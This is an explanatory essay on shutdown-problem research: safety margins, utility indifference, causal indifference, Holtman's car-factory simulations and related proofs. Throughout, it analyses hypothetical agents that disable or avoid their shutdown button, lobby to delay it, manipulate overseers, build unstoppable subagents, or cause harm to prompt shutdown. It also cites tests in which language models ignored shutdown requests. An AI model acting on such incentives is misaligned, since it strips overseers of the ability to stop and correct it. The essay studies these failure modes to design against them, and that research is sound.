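# Permissive and prohibitive safety guarantees in AI alignment proposals

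## The difference between having no reason to do harm and having a reason not to

Engineers can try to physically block an AI system from unsafe acts, such as disabling its off button, or they can try to shape its motives so that it would not choose those acts even if it could. Proposals that work on motives offer one of two guarantees. Loosely speaking, a permissive guarantee leaves the system with no reason to do harm, while a prohibitive guarantee gives it a reason not to. More precisely, a permissive guarantee means that no unsafe option is better for the system than its best safe option, though one may be equally good. A prohibitive guarantee is stronger and means that every unsafe option is strictly worse for the system than its best safe option.

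### Values, preferences and the safety margin

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses among actions, such as a robot, a chess program, or a chatbot with access to a computer. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In reinforcement learning, systems learn by trial and error. Programmers assign a number, the reward, to what happens after each action, and training pushes the policy toward actions that bring more reward over time. Decision theorists use a related number, utility, for how good an outcome is according to the agent's preferences. Since an agent seldom knows which outcome will follow, they rank actions by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. An even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, the same as a certain 5. "Value" below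 means expected utility, or expected total reward for a reinforcement learner.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from weak preference, which means ranking one option at least as high as another. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but does not weakly prefer Y to X. It is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other. If it weakly prefers neither to the other, its preferences are incomplete. When options have numerical values, the agent strictly prefers the option with the higher value and is indifferent between options with equal values. These definitions don't presuppose an inner life, and Thornley suggests that readers who object to saying that machines want things can treat it as shorthand for saying that machines act as if they do.

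Now sort the options in some situation into safe and unsafe ones. The safety margin $m$ is the value to the agent of its best safe option minus the value of its best unsafe option:

$$m = V(\text{best safe}) - V(\text{best unsafe})$$

A permissive guarantee means that the margin $m$ is at least zero ($m \ge 0$) in every situation it covers. A prohibitive guarantee means that $m > 0$ in those situations, assuming finitely many options. Suppose a robot that sorts parcels has a shutdown button, which is the standard example used to represent any way people can stop an agent. Leaving the button alone is worth 100 to the robot. If disabling it is worth 130, because a robot that nobody can stop sorts more parcels, then $m = -30$ and neither guarantee holds. If the designers adjust the rewards so that disabling the button is also worth 100, the margin is zero, which satisfies only the permissive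 guarantee. If they reduce the value of disabling it to 95, the margin is 5, so disabling the button is strictly worse than leaving it alone, as a prohibitive guarantee requires.

"Permissive" and "prohibitive" are descriptive labels, not standard terms. Researchers mostly write that an agent has "no incentive" to do something or "an incentive not to", and the two phrases are easy to confuse. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot has no incentive to switch itself off and a positive incentive not to disable the switch. The paper measures the incentive to leave the decision to a human as the difference in value between doing so and the next best option, which is in effect a safety margin. Its main theorem distinguishes a non-negative incentive from a strictly positive one. In *Path-Specific Objectives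 for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) make the weaker claim that their agents have no incentive to control certain parts of the world, and distinguish this from trying not to influence those parts.

Under the formal definitions, the absence of an incentive is a weak guarantee. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines an optimal policy as any policy that maximises expected utility, and there can be several. An agent has an incentive to respond to a feature of the world only if every optimal policy responds to it. Without this incentive, at least one optimal policy ignores the feature, but others may still respond to it.

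### Ties, costs and side benefits

When $m = 0$, the agent's values do not determine what it does, so its choice depends on a tie-breaking rule, which may be based on chance, the order of the actions, habit, or training history. The usual software routine for finding a maximum returns the first one in the list, so the parcel robot might leave its button alone only because a programmer typed "leave" above "disable". Theorists make the rule explicit where they need a definite answer. For example, Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, breaks ties using a fixed order of actions. If designers know the rule and it favours the safe option, an exact tie is safe.

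The trouble is keeping it exact. Thornley points out that indifference is sensitive to every sweetening and souring: improve one of two equally good options by any amount, and the agent strictly prefers it. An unsafe act usually comes with small gains and losses of its own, quite apart from the incentive that the designers removed. Let $c$ be what the act costs the agent, in effort or time for instance. Let $b$ be its side benefit, a gain that has nothing to do with the removed incentive. Starting from a tie, the unsafe option is now worth $V(\text{best safe}) - c + b$, so

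$$m = c - b$$

If dismantling the button takes the robot 2 units of effort and yields reusable parts worth 3, the margin is $-1$, and the robot dismantles the button even though it has no interest in avoiding shutdown. If the parts are worthless to it, the effort alone produces a margin of 2, and the robot strictly prefers the safe option, though nobody designed it to. A designer who engineers a tie controls only one term in the comparison, while $b$ and $c$ depend on the agent's situation.

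The disadvantage of tampering, $c$, need not be effort. Thornley's first theorem assumes that an agent cares only about what follows from tampering with its button, not about whether it has tampered. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this implausible once a person has asked the agent to stop, because an agent that cares about respecting human preferences would count the tampering itself against the option, which would add to $c$. It would add nothing for an agent that doesn't care about respecting those preferences, and Thorstad's point leaves open how large the addition would be compared with $b$.

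The three threats to a guarantee are exact ties, noise, and distribution shift. Noise can affect the agent's estimates of value or its choice of action. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in an agent's training and those it meets later.

### What noise does to a margin

Thornley assumes that an agent reliably avoids any action it strictly disprefers. On that assumption the size of the margin is irrelevant, and a billionth of a unit does as well as a thousand units. Real agents are noisier. A common model of a noisy chooser is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann exploration, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* presents as a way for learners to try out different actions. The agent picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{V/T}$, where $V$ is the option's value and $T$ is a "temperature". At high temperatures the choice is close to random, and as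 $T$ falls to zero the agent simply takes the best option, as *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same function for a human who sometimes errs when little is at stake.)

With one safe and one unsafe option, only the difference in value matters:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m/T}}$$

With one unsafe option and one safe option, the chance that the robot chooses the unsafe one is 50% at a tie and about 0.7% at $m = 5T$. But there is rarely just one unsafe option. The robot could unplug the button, jam it, hide it, or talk the operator out of pressing it. With $k$ equally good unsafe options and one safe option, the chance that it chooses an unsafe one is $k/(k + e^{m/T})$.

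| Safety margin | One unsafe option | 99 unsafe options | One unsafe option, at least once in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| $T$ | 27% | 97% | almost 100% |
| $5T$ | 0.7% | 40% | 99.9% |
| $10T$ | 0.005% | 0.45% | 4.4% |

The 99 variants in effect cut the margin by $T \ln 99$, or about $4.6T$. That nearly eliminates a margin of $5T$ but removes less than half of a margin of $10T$. Some of this effect is an artefact of the softmax rule, which depends on how the modeller divides up the options, and 99 near-copies of one act perhaps shouldn't count as 99 acts. Still, an agent that picks at random among equally valued options will mostly pick from the larger group.

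A margin helps here only because softmax noise depends on value. The same survey describes a cruder rule, under which the agent takes the best action by default but, with some fixed probability, picks one at random. When it picks at random, it is as likely to try a hopeless alternative as a promising one. Suppose the agent acts at random 1% of the time and 99 of its 100 options are unsafe. If the safe option has the highest value, the chance of an unsafe act is about 1%, however large the margin. To lower that chance, someone has to reduce the randomness or remove unsafe options.

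Suppose instead that the noise is in valuation, so the agent always takes the option that looks best but may misjudge each value by up to $d$. At worst it underrates the best safe option by $d$ and overrates an unsafe one by $d$, which shrinks the gap it perceives to $m - 2d$. Safety is therefore assured only when $m$ exceeds $2d$. Kolomeytsev proves more generally that an error of size $\Lambda$ in the scores can make the agent pick a worse action only where the action gap, the difference between the best and second-best values, is at most $2\Lambda$. Kolomeytsev also constructs a family of decisions in which the choice flips exactly when the gap is below that limit, so the factor of two cannot be reduced. Unlike the softmax figures, the $2d$ rule holds for any number of unsafe variants. At $m = 0$ it gives no assurance for any positive $d$.

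Engineers also have reasons to want a wide gap in value between the best action and the next best. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that can eat cake for an immediate reward, but with a 50% chance of landing in a permanently bad state. Abstaining is better by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, so an agent whose estimates are off by $\epsilon$ may eat cake at every opportunity. The paper introduces learning rules that widen the gap without making a suboptimal action look optimal. In a simulated bicycle task, these rules produce policies that keep the bicycle upright earlier in training.

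A near-tie between actions matters little for ordinary performance. A small gap in value makes the agent more likely to choose wrongly, but the regret from the wrong choice is also small, as *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) concludes that a learner "should not worry" about gaps that are tiny compared with its estimation errors. This is right if we measure the loss in the agent's own value, where errors of up to $d$ in its estimates lose at most $2d$. But the people who wanted the button to work measure the loss on a different scale, and the mathematics doesn't relate the two. The designers of a permissive guarantee deliberately create a near-tie by ensuring that the agent loses no value by acting harmfully, so the usual reason for ignoring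 near-ties doesn't apply there.

### Small chances over many decisions

If each decision independently has a chance $p$ of producing an unsafe act, the chance of at least one unsafe act in $n$ decisions is $1 - (1 - p)^n$. The last column of the table applies this formula to the softmax agent. A margin that seemed adequate for a single decision gives almost no protection over a thousand.

Tests of current language models give a sense of realistic failure rates, though none of these models comes with either kind of guarantee. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of work in progress and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of software-repair tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in replayed sessions with real developers. Over 100 requests, those rates would give a 55%,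 97% and 76% chance of at least one failure if failures were independent. That assumption is a generous simplification because the failures cluster in a few models (four of the seven had none in the developer sessions), so the pooled figures overstate the risk from a typical model and understate it from the worst.

To keep the total chance of an unsafe act below $\delta$ over $n$ decisions, a softmax agent with one unsafe option needs a margin of roughly $T \ln(n/\delta)$. For a million decisions and a total chance of 1%, this is about $18T$. Because the required margin grows so slowly with the number of decisions, a designer who can produce a margin of $5T$ may well be able to produce an adequate one, but a designer who can only produce ties has no margin to increase.

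### Unfamiliar situations

Distribution shift is harder to quantify, because $d$ and $T$ describe an agent in circumstances where someone has measured it, and the margin may be different in a new situation. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 27B showed the largest change. With the same six shutdown prompts, its non-compliance rate went from 0.9% on the software-repair tasks to 11.7% on the command-line tasks.

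Thorstad examines a pessimistic argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar from 2023, which concludes that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown when it reaches a new state where it can shut down or carry on. They suppose that training fixes the agent's behaviour in the states it visits, leaves the rewards of all other states open, and makes every reward function that fits the training equally likely. If a reward function favours shutting down, one can swap the reward of being shut down with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning. Under the swapped function, shutting down is no longer the best option for a sufficiently patient agent. The swapped function fits the training equally well, so it is just as likely as the original. Each further state to which the agent can keep returning supplies another such function, so the functions that favour carrying on outnumber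 those that favour shutting down.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, arguing that present-day agents, like people, learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases. A person who would not steal a garden snake will not steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. This seems right as a criticism of the theorem, but it doesn't establish that agents will carry over the features their designers had in mind. Thorstad grants that more experience with shutdown requests in training might improve safety.

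Distribution shift threatens prohibitive guarantees too, since a penalty learned in one setting can fail to apply in another. But an agent that values the safe option 5 points above the unsafe one will still prefer it after any change that improves the unsafe option by less than 5 relative to the safe one. If a permissive guarantee only makes the two options tie, any such improvement, however small, makes the agent prefer the unsafe one.

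### Why anyone would settle for a tie

The first argument against always aiming for the strict version is that a prohibition requires someone to say what is prohibited. Farquhar and colleagues consider content recommendation systems that could get more reward by changing what their users like. To penalise bad changes in users' preferences, someone would have to write down which preferences are good, a task they call unenviable. Removing the incentive to change preferences at all only requires identifying them as something the agent should have no reason to steer.

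In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) claim a similar advantage for indifference methods. These methods change an agent's rewards, or how it learns from them, and are meant to leave it no reason to influence a chosen event. They argue that the methods work even when a reward is too complex for people to understand fully, because the designer manipulates it from outside without having to spell out what it implies.

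In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) propose an algorithm that imposes explicit constraints on the agent, including that the human overseer always asks for shutdown when it is needed. Whether shutdown is needed depends on what is good for the human, so the constraint contains the human's true utility function. Anyone who could write that function down could have the agent maximise it directly, and would have much less use for the constraint.

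The argument has limits. Farquhar and colleagues concede that removing an incentive to influence something leads to safe outcomes only if that thing is "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, and they call proving stability an open challenge. The strength of the argument also depends on the act. Nobody can list all the objectionable ways to shift a person's political beliefs, but shutting down on request is much easier to specify. Carey and Everitt say that obeying a shutdown request involves no value judgment, although the agent still has to understand what shutting down means. Some of that meaning has to be specified for a system that has delegated work to other programs or that runs an electricity network.

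## Utility indifference and the shutdown button

Thornley's theorems suggest that most agents will care whether someone presses their shutdown button, so a designer who wants an indifferent agent has to build in that indifference. The oldest method is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2010. When people stop the agent, it receives a compensating reward equal to what it expected from continuing, so it gains nothing by avoiding the button or by pressing it. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, credits Armstrong with the first technical proposal on any part of corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, people's attempts to correct or stop it.

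### Building the correction term

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper that Armstrong co-wrote, look for one utility function $U$ that combines two others. The normal utility $U_N$ describes the agent's task, and its designers don't fully trust it. The shutdown utility $U_S$ rewards shutting down safely. An agent that maximises $U$ should meet five requirements:

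1. It has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents (other agents that act for it) only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises $U_N$.

Requirements 2 and 3 are permissive, since the system only has to lack a particular incentive. Requirements 1 and 4 are closer to prohibitive guarantees, since the system must have an incentive to do the safe thing.

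In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent takes a first action $a_1$, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and takes a second action $a_2$. The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use $U_N$ if nobody presses and $U_S$ if somebody does. Suppose that continuing to run is worth 100 to the parcel robot, shutting down is worth 0, and there is a 30% chance of a press. Leaving the button alone is worth $0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 0 = 70$, while disabling it is worth 100, so the safety margin is −30. If the designers raise the value of shutting down to 200, the robot prefers to be stopped and presses the button itself. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general. They consider the second potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press it.

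A shutdown value of exactly 100 would balance the two cases, but only until the robot's prospects change. If it wins the lottery, running on becomes worth more than 100 and it wants to avoid the button again. The designers therefore let the agent's own expectations set the correction:

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses} \end{cases}$$

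$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

Here $o$ is the observation. The first term of $f$ gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. After the first action, $f$ is a fixed number and can't affect the choice of the second action. An agent that sees a press therefore does whatever $U_S$ ranks highest, which is to shut down. Before the press, the first action has expected utility $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$ whether or not a press follows.

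For the parcel robot, $f = 100 - 0 = 100$. Leaving the button alone is now worth $0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times (0 + 100) = 100$, the same as disabling it. As with any tie, the side effects of disabling can then tip the balance:

| Side effect of disabling the button | Leave it alone | Disable it | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Parts worth 1 | 100 | 101 | −1 |
| Effort costing 1 | 100 | 99 | 1 |

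Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would not give up any $U_N$, however little, to change the probability of a press. This covers the last row of the table for any loss of $U_N$. By the same equation, though, the agent would disable the button for any gain in $U_N$, however small.

When disabling the button carries a utility penalty, the correction doesn't need to be exact. If $f$ is too low by $e$, leaving the button alone is worth $100 - 0.3e$, and the robot still prefers that to 99 as long as $e$ is below about 3.3. Soares and colleagues make the general point in a footnote that an approximate value may be enough if the penalty for manipulation is large, but it must be more accurate as the penalty shrinks.

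An alternative to indifference is to penalise interference with the button. Soares and colleagues argue that if an agent gains by deceiving its programmers, penalising deception makes it search for ways to influence them that its definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. A system that never runs the search seems safer than one whose search is expected to fail. This is a good reason to remove an incentive before adding a penalty, but indifference removes only one incentive, and the agent may still interfere with the button for side benefits.

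*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a trivial side benefit leads an AI system to avoid its shutdown button. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent tries to serve a person whose goals it has to infer.) A programming error gives the system a faulty reward function 10% of the time, and in half of those cases it does damage valued at −50 unless someone stops it. The system can either pass through a state where people can press the button or go around it. The designers use a simple form of indifference, in which shutting down gives the system the reward it would otherwise expect once it has reached the button. If going around the button brings the system a trivial loss, it goes to the button, and people can achieve an expected value of 0.9. If going around brings a trivial gain, it avoids the button. The damage then lowers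 the expected value by 2.5, and since people can never gain more than 2 from the game, no strategy of theirs can make it worth playing. Carey considers a small gain as realistic as a small loss, because the system might find another use for the button's physical or computational resources.

According to Carey, keeping the agent exactly indifferent at every moment doesn't solve this, because the action it selects will then often be "undefined". Having it defer to people whenever it is indifferent would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy, since an agent that is always indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative would defer whenever it could shut down or affect the chance of shutdown. This objection is strongest for an agent that has to ask before every step, and constant deference might be tolerable in a slower system that makes few decisions.

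### The car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory and can predict its world perfectly. In each time step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 before people press a "stop petrol car production" button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step 6.

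Without a correction term, the agent lobbies to delay the button press even when lobbying has little effect. If each effort delays the press by at least one and a half steps, the button is never pressed. Holtman first tries changing the reward for electric cars built after the press. The agent lobbies for a later press at 1.5 and an earlier one at 2.5, and it stops lobbying only at 2. The correction term achieves this balance automatically, so the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that, regardless of its lobbying power.

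Holtman then lets the agent press or disable the button directly in step 3, and varies how many cars the agent builds while doing so. In the traces below, `p` is a step spent building petrol cars, `e` is a step spent building electric cars, `#` is the moment the button goes down, `P` is the agent pressing the button, and `D` is the agent disabling it.

| Output while pressing or disabling | Best action traces |
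|---|---|
| 98% or 99% of normal | `pppppp#eeee…` |
| 100% | `pppppp#eeee…`, `ppP#eeee…`, `ppDpppp…` |
| 101% or 102% | `ppP#eeee…`, `ppDpppp…` |

The simulator prints every trace that ties for best, whereas an actual agent would pick one, and Holtman's definition doesn't specify how. At 99%, a loss of a tenth of a car is enough to deter the agent from interfering with the button. At 101%, a gain of a tenth of a car is enough to make it interfere, but it is still indifferent between pressing the button and disabling it. For the people in the simulation, petrol production ends three steps early if the agent presses the button and never ends if the agent disables it.

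Holtman proposes ensuring that interference with the button always reduces the agent's output, and putting the most effort into making the button hard to disable, since an agent that silently disables it is the more dangerous case. In one design, an operations centre keeps sending the agent a signed message that permits it to continue, and the agent treats a missing message as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or attack the centre. Holtman says such measures are typically not very difficult, which seems right when the benefits of interference are expected ones, such as the value of spare parts. But the measures work only while nothing in the agent's task makes the gain from interference larger than the loss of output. Holtman acknowledges this risk when discussing attackers who might deliberately create such conditions.

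### Why the agent neglects its shutdown equipment

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to write software for heavy construction machinery. Suppose that making the machines halt on command reduces the project's value from 100 to 99. Suppose also that a press is worth 0 under $U_S$ if the machines stop and −1,000 if they don't. With stoppable machines the correction is $99 - 0 = 99$, so the agent gets $0 + 99 = 99$ after a press. With unstoppable ones the correction is $100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}100$, so it gets $-1{,}000 + 1{,}100 = 100$. The agent builds the unstoppable machines, however bad their failure to stop is under $U_S$, because the correction offsets the damage.

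Requirement 4 therefore fails. Soares and colleagues think this may be hard to fix, because an agent that acts exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser before the button is pressed can't also sacrifice any $U_N$ to stay stoppable. Arbital describes the same flaw in Armstrong's 2010 version, which subtracts the shutdown utility, so anything that makes a shutdown go worse increases the compensation. Soares and colleagues report that a later version by Armstrong avoids the problem but makes the agent take bad gambles, as if it had false beliefs.

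Holtman's simulations show both kinds of neglect. In one, the agent will lose its ability to build electric cars at step 10 unless it gives up the production of one car at step 3. The uncorrected agent makes this sacrifice but the corrected agent doesn't, so after the button is pressed it builds electric cars for only three steps and then stands idle. In another, the agent can add a second petrol-car line run by a subagent. Building the subagent takes the same resources with or without a stop function, and the corrected agent is indifferent between the two versions.

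Holtman gets the desired behaviour in both cases by adding a large finite penalty for any state from which the agent could not achieve a minimum of shutdown utility. The penalty helps only where the problem affects the shutdown utility. If a subagent makes petrol engines rather than whole cars, its output does not affect that utility, so the main agent has no reason to make the subagent stoppable.

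The other option is to weaken the correction. If Holtman applies only 90% of it, the agent builds the stoppable line but also lobbies twice to delay the press. The agent now cares a little about what happens after a press, so it has a reason to prepare for one and a reason to avoid one. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a similar adjustment to make the correction term more stable, since an agent would otherwise neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. They cancel only a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of what the agent expects under its new goal.

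Holtman's agent has some reason to keep its correction term. Without the term, it would waste output on lobbying, which is a loss by its current goals. In one simulation, a stranger offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the term, and it refuses four cars but accepts six. Holtman argues that Soares and colleagues missed this incentive partly because they treated the utility function as outside the world and unchangeable. But the incentive is small, worth between four and six cars, and it protects only the agent's own goals, not its equipment or subagents.

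### Managing the news

Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can first build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Under the formula, each action is worth the expected $U_N$ given that the button isn't pressed. Watching is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$. If the agent builds the arm, the button isn't pressed only when the coin lands heads, so building it is worth 10. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the toss.

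Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", David Lewis's phrase from his criticism of decision theories that favour actions because they are good signs. The safe option is worth 5 and the unsafe one 10, so the margin is −5 and even the permissive guarantee fails. An agent with no access to its own shutdown button could instead commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button for it. It also benefits from removing anything that would stop it after good news. If people are likely to shut it down when it gets something it badly wants, it has a reason to change those people.

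Fixing the weights of the two cases in advance doesn't help. Arbital describes an agent that always gives the no-press case a weight of 75%, whatever the actual chance of a press. If an asteroid is 99% likely to hit Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button only if the asteroid strikes. The strike then falls entirely in the case with a weight of 25%, so the agent calculates that its commitment has made a strike much less likely.

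The error is to calculate the compensation before the news arrives. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid it with a "corrective reward", one of five indifference methods they catalogue. Their example is a robot at a concert venue that hands out wristbands to adults and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot loses 1 point for asking for identification or being caught in a mistake, and gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Since staff check only 1% of guests, it gives everybody a wristband, worth 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.5 for judging honestly by appearance.

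Three of the methods let a reward depend on an event, such as a guest having a wristband, without giving the agent a reason to influence that event. A compound reward uses only events the agent can't influence. A policy counterfactual bases the reward on what would have happened under a fixed default policy, such as whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone. A causal counterfactual counts only cases where something outside the agent's control determines the event, such as the 1% in which staff check the guest. The fourth method, effective disbelief, fixes the agent's reward whenever an event happens, so the agent acts as if the event could never happen.

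The corrective reward is for switching an agent from one reward function $R$ to another, $R'$. At the switch, the agent receives

$$C = V^*(R, h) - V(R', h)$$

where $h$ is everything that has happened so far, $V^*(R,h)$ is the most it could still expect under the old function, and $V(R',h)$ is what it expects to get under the new one. If the coin has landed tails, $h$ includes that fact and the old function offers 0. Building the arm is now worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$, the same as watching. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the switch at a set time. Holtman calculates the same difference whenever the button goes down.

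In an online exchange in 2025, a defender of indifference argued that this adjustment fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals at any moment without giving it a reason to control the switch. The coin example and the absence of lobbying in Holtman's factory support this. But the agent now values the arm and the coin equally, so it would still build an arm that had some other use. It also won't prepare for a change of goal, even when preparing would take very little effort. In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent knows exactly when the button will be pressed, yet it spends the last step before the press improving a petrol line that it will never use.

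### Causal indifference

To make an agent prepare for a press without trying to influence it, Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, imagines a hidden die. With a tiny probability $\epsilon$ the die jams the button so that nobody can press it, and with the same probability it makes the button go down by itself. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees whether the button has gone down but never sees the die, and its utility counts only the two rare cases. It pursues its normal goal in the first and its shutdown goal in the second. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in either case, so the agent has no reason to do so. In the notation of Carey and Everitt, it maximises

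$$E[U_N \mid do(\text{no press})] + E[U_S \mid do(\text{press})]$$

where $do$ means that something outside the agent's control sets the event, so that the event carries no news about anything else. The arm in the coin example therefore gains the agent nothing.

The other repair concerns subagents. With equal weights on the two cases, stoppable construction machines are worth $0.5 \times 99 + 0.5 \times 0 = 49.5$, and unstoppable ones $0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = -450$. The agent therefore gives up 1 unit to keep the machines stoppable and comes out almost 500 ahead. Causal indifference thus gives the agent a reason to remain able to shut down, but still leaves it indifferent to whether anyone tells it to. Taylor notes that before the button press, the agent will also gather resources and postpone important decisions, because it will soon learn which goal to pursue.

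Taylor thinks the method fails, for two reasons. First, the agent acts as if the button's position were unrelated to whether anyone tried to press it, so it will accept bets that make sense only if that were true. Second, the agent cares about the case where the button jams. People who press a jammed button might resort to bombs, which would interfere with the agent's normal goal, so it has a reason to manipulate them beforehand into not resisting. This may be worse than indifference, because the agent has a positive incentive to weaken people's backup plan even though it leaves the button alone.

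### Indifference and sane bets

Are these odd beliefs a flaw in particular formulas, or the price of indifference itself? Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, argues that they are partly the price, using two conditions that both look reasonable:

- Weak indifference: if action A has a higher expected utility than B given that an event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers A. It should never pay just to change the event's probability.
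- Sane pure bets: if A and B make the event equally likely and A has a higher expected utility, the agent prefers A.

In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier talks the country he visits into surrendering, so that country loses with 90% probability. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

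| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Sane betting requires the agent to bet against whichever country the courier visits. Weak indifference requires it to prefer that a bet on either country be carried to that country rather than to the other, because the bet then pays 0.1 more whoever wins. Each condition imposes two preferences, and the four together form a circle, so no agent with consistent preferences can satisfy both conditions here.

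The proof is sound, but it applies differently to the agents above. A causally indifferent agent gives a fixed weight $q$ to a Northland victory. It bets sensibly on the courier's trip to Northland only if $q$ is below 0.45, and on the trip to Southland only if $q$ is above 0.55, so it always gets at least one bet wrong. The agent in *Corrigibility* does worse. Audere points out that it would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses its button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if a press is almost certain.

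An agent whose compensation depends on everything that has happened by the time of the press makes the opposite trade-off. Holtman proves that, before the press, it chooses exactly as it would with its normal reward function alone. It therefore takes the sensible bets worth 0.8, but it also gives up 0.1 to change who wins, so it isn't indifferent. If it can bet on its own shutdown, it will bet well and then have a stake in whether anyone presses the button. Holtman likewise notes that the correction doesn't cancel an incentive to press or disable the button that is already part of the normal reward. The claim from 2025 therefore holds only for goals that don't depend on the button, which is a real limitation for an agent that works among people who can make its rewards depend on almost anything.

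Audere concludes that a solution to the shutdown problem must break one of the conditions, preferably in a limited and predictable way, not that the problem is unsolvable. A commenter on the post doubts that sane betting is desirable. An agent that wants to raise human intelligence could run careful trials, or it could release a virus that also makes people love the agent and never want to shut it down. If the chance of the button being pressed is almost zero either way and the virus works sooner, an agent that bets sanely would prefer the virus. This is a fair objection to treating sane betting as a safety requirement, but the paperclip bet is still foolish.

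### What Carey and Everitt prove

Carey and Everitt ask when indifference would be enough to keep people in control. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it obeys every shutdown request, ensures that its overseer is vigilant (asks for shutdown whenever stopping would be better), and never makes itself so indispensable that stopping it would do harm. Weak shutdown instructability relaxes only the first condition. The agent obeys the requests that occur under its policy, but may ignore requests in situations where its overseer would never normally make them, and these may be the requests that matter under distribution shift.

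They prove that utility indifference, with a large enough penalty in $U_S$ for failing to shut down, produces a weakly shutdown instructable agent under four assumptions:

1. Every first decision that is best for the normal task, supposing that no shutdown request comes, leaves the overseer vigilant.
2. Every such decision also leaves the agent able to obey.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that the overseer will ask for shutdown and some chance that they won't.
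4. Shutting the agent down never does harm on average, whatever it has done.

The first two assumptions cover every best decision, including tied ones. Suppose dismantling the button ties with leaving it alone but would make the robot unable to obey. Then the second assumption fails and the proof doesn't apply. The proof assumes that every tied option is safe, so it doesn't show that indifference makes ties safe.

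Causal indifference gives full shutdown instructability under a weaker condition. Some way of acting must allow the agent to obey, but not every best first decision has to. Carey and Everitt still have to assume that the agent's best policy leaves the overseer vigilant and makes shutdown harmless. In their example where this assumption fails, an agent can manipulate its overseer into sometimes failing to ask for shutdown when they want it, and it receives a bonus $\gamma$ for doing so. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the overseer for any $\gamma$ above zero. The overseer's expected utility is then −0.25, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

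## Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

Indifference methods require someone to calculate how to compensate an agent for being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how agents learn from being stopped and found that one standard algorithm needs no compensation. They wanted people to be able to stop an agent repeatedly during training without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. They call such an agent safely interruptible, meaning that it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Armstrong's post *corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* distinguishes this from corrigibility, which it defines as safely changing an agent's values. An interruption temporarily changes only the agent's behavior.

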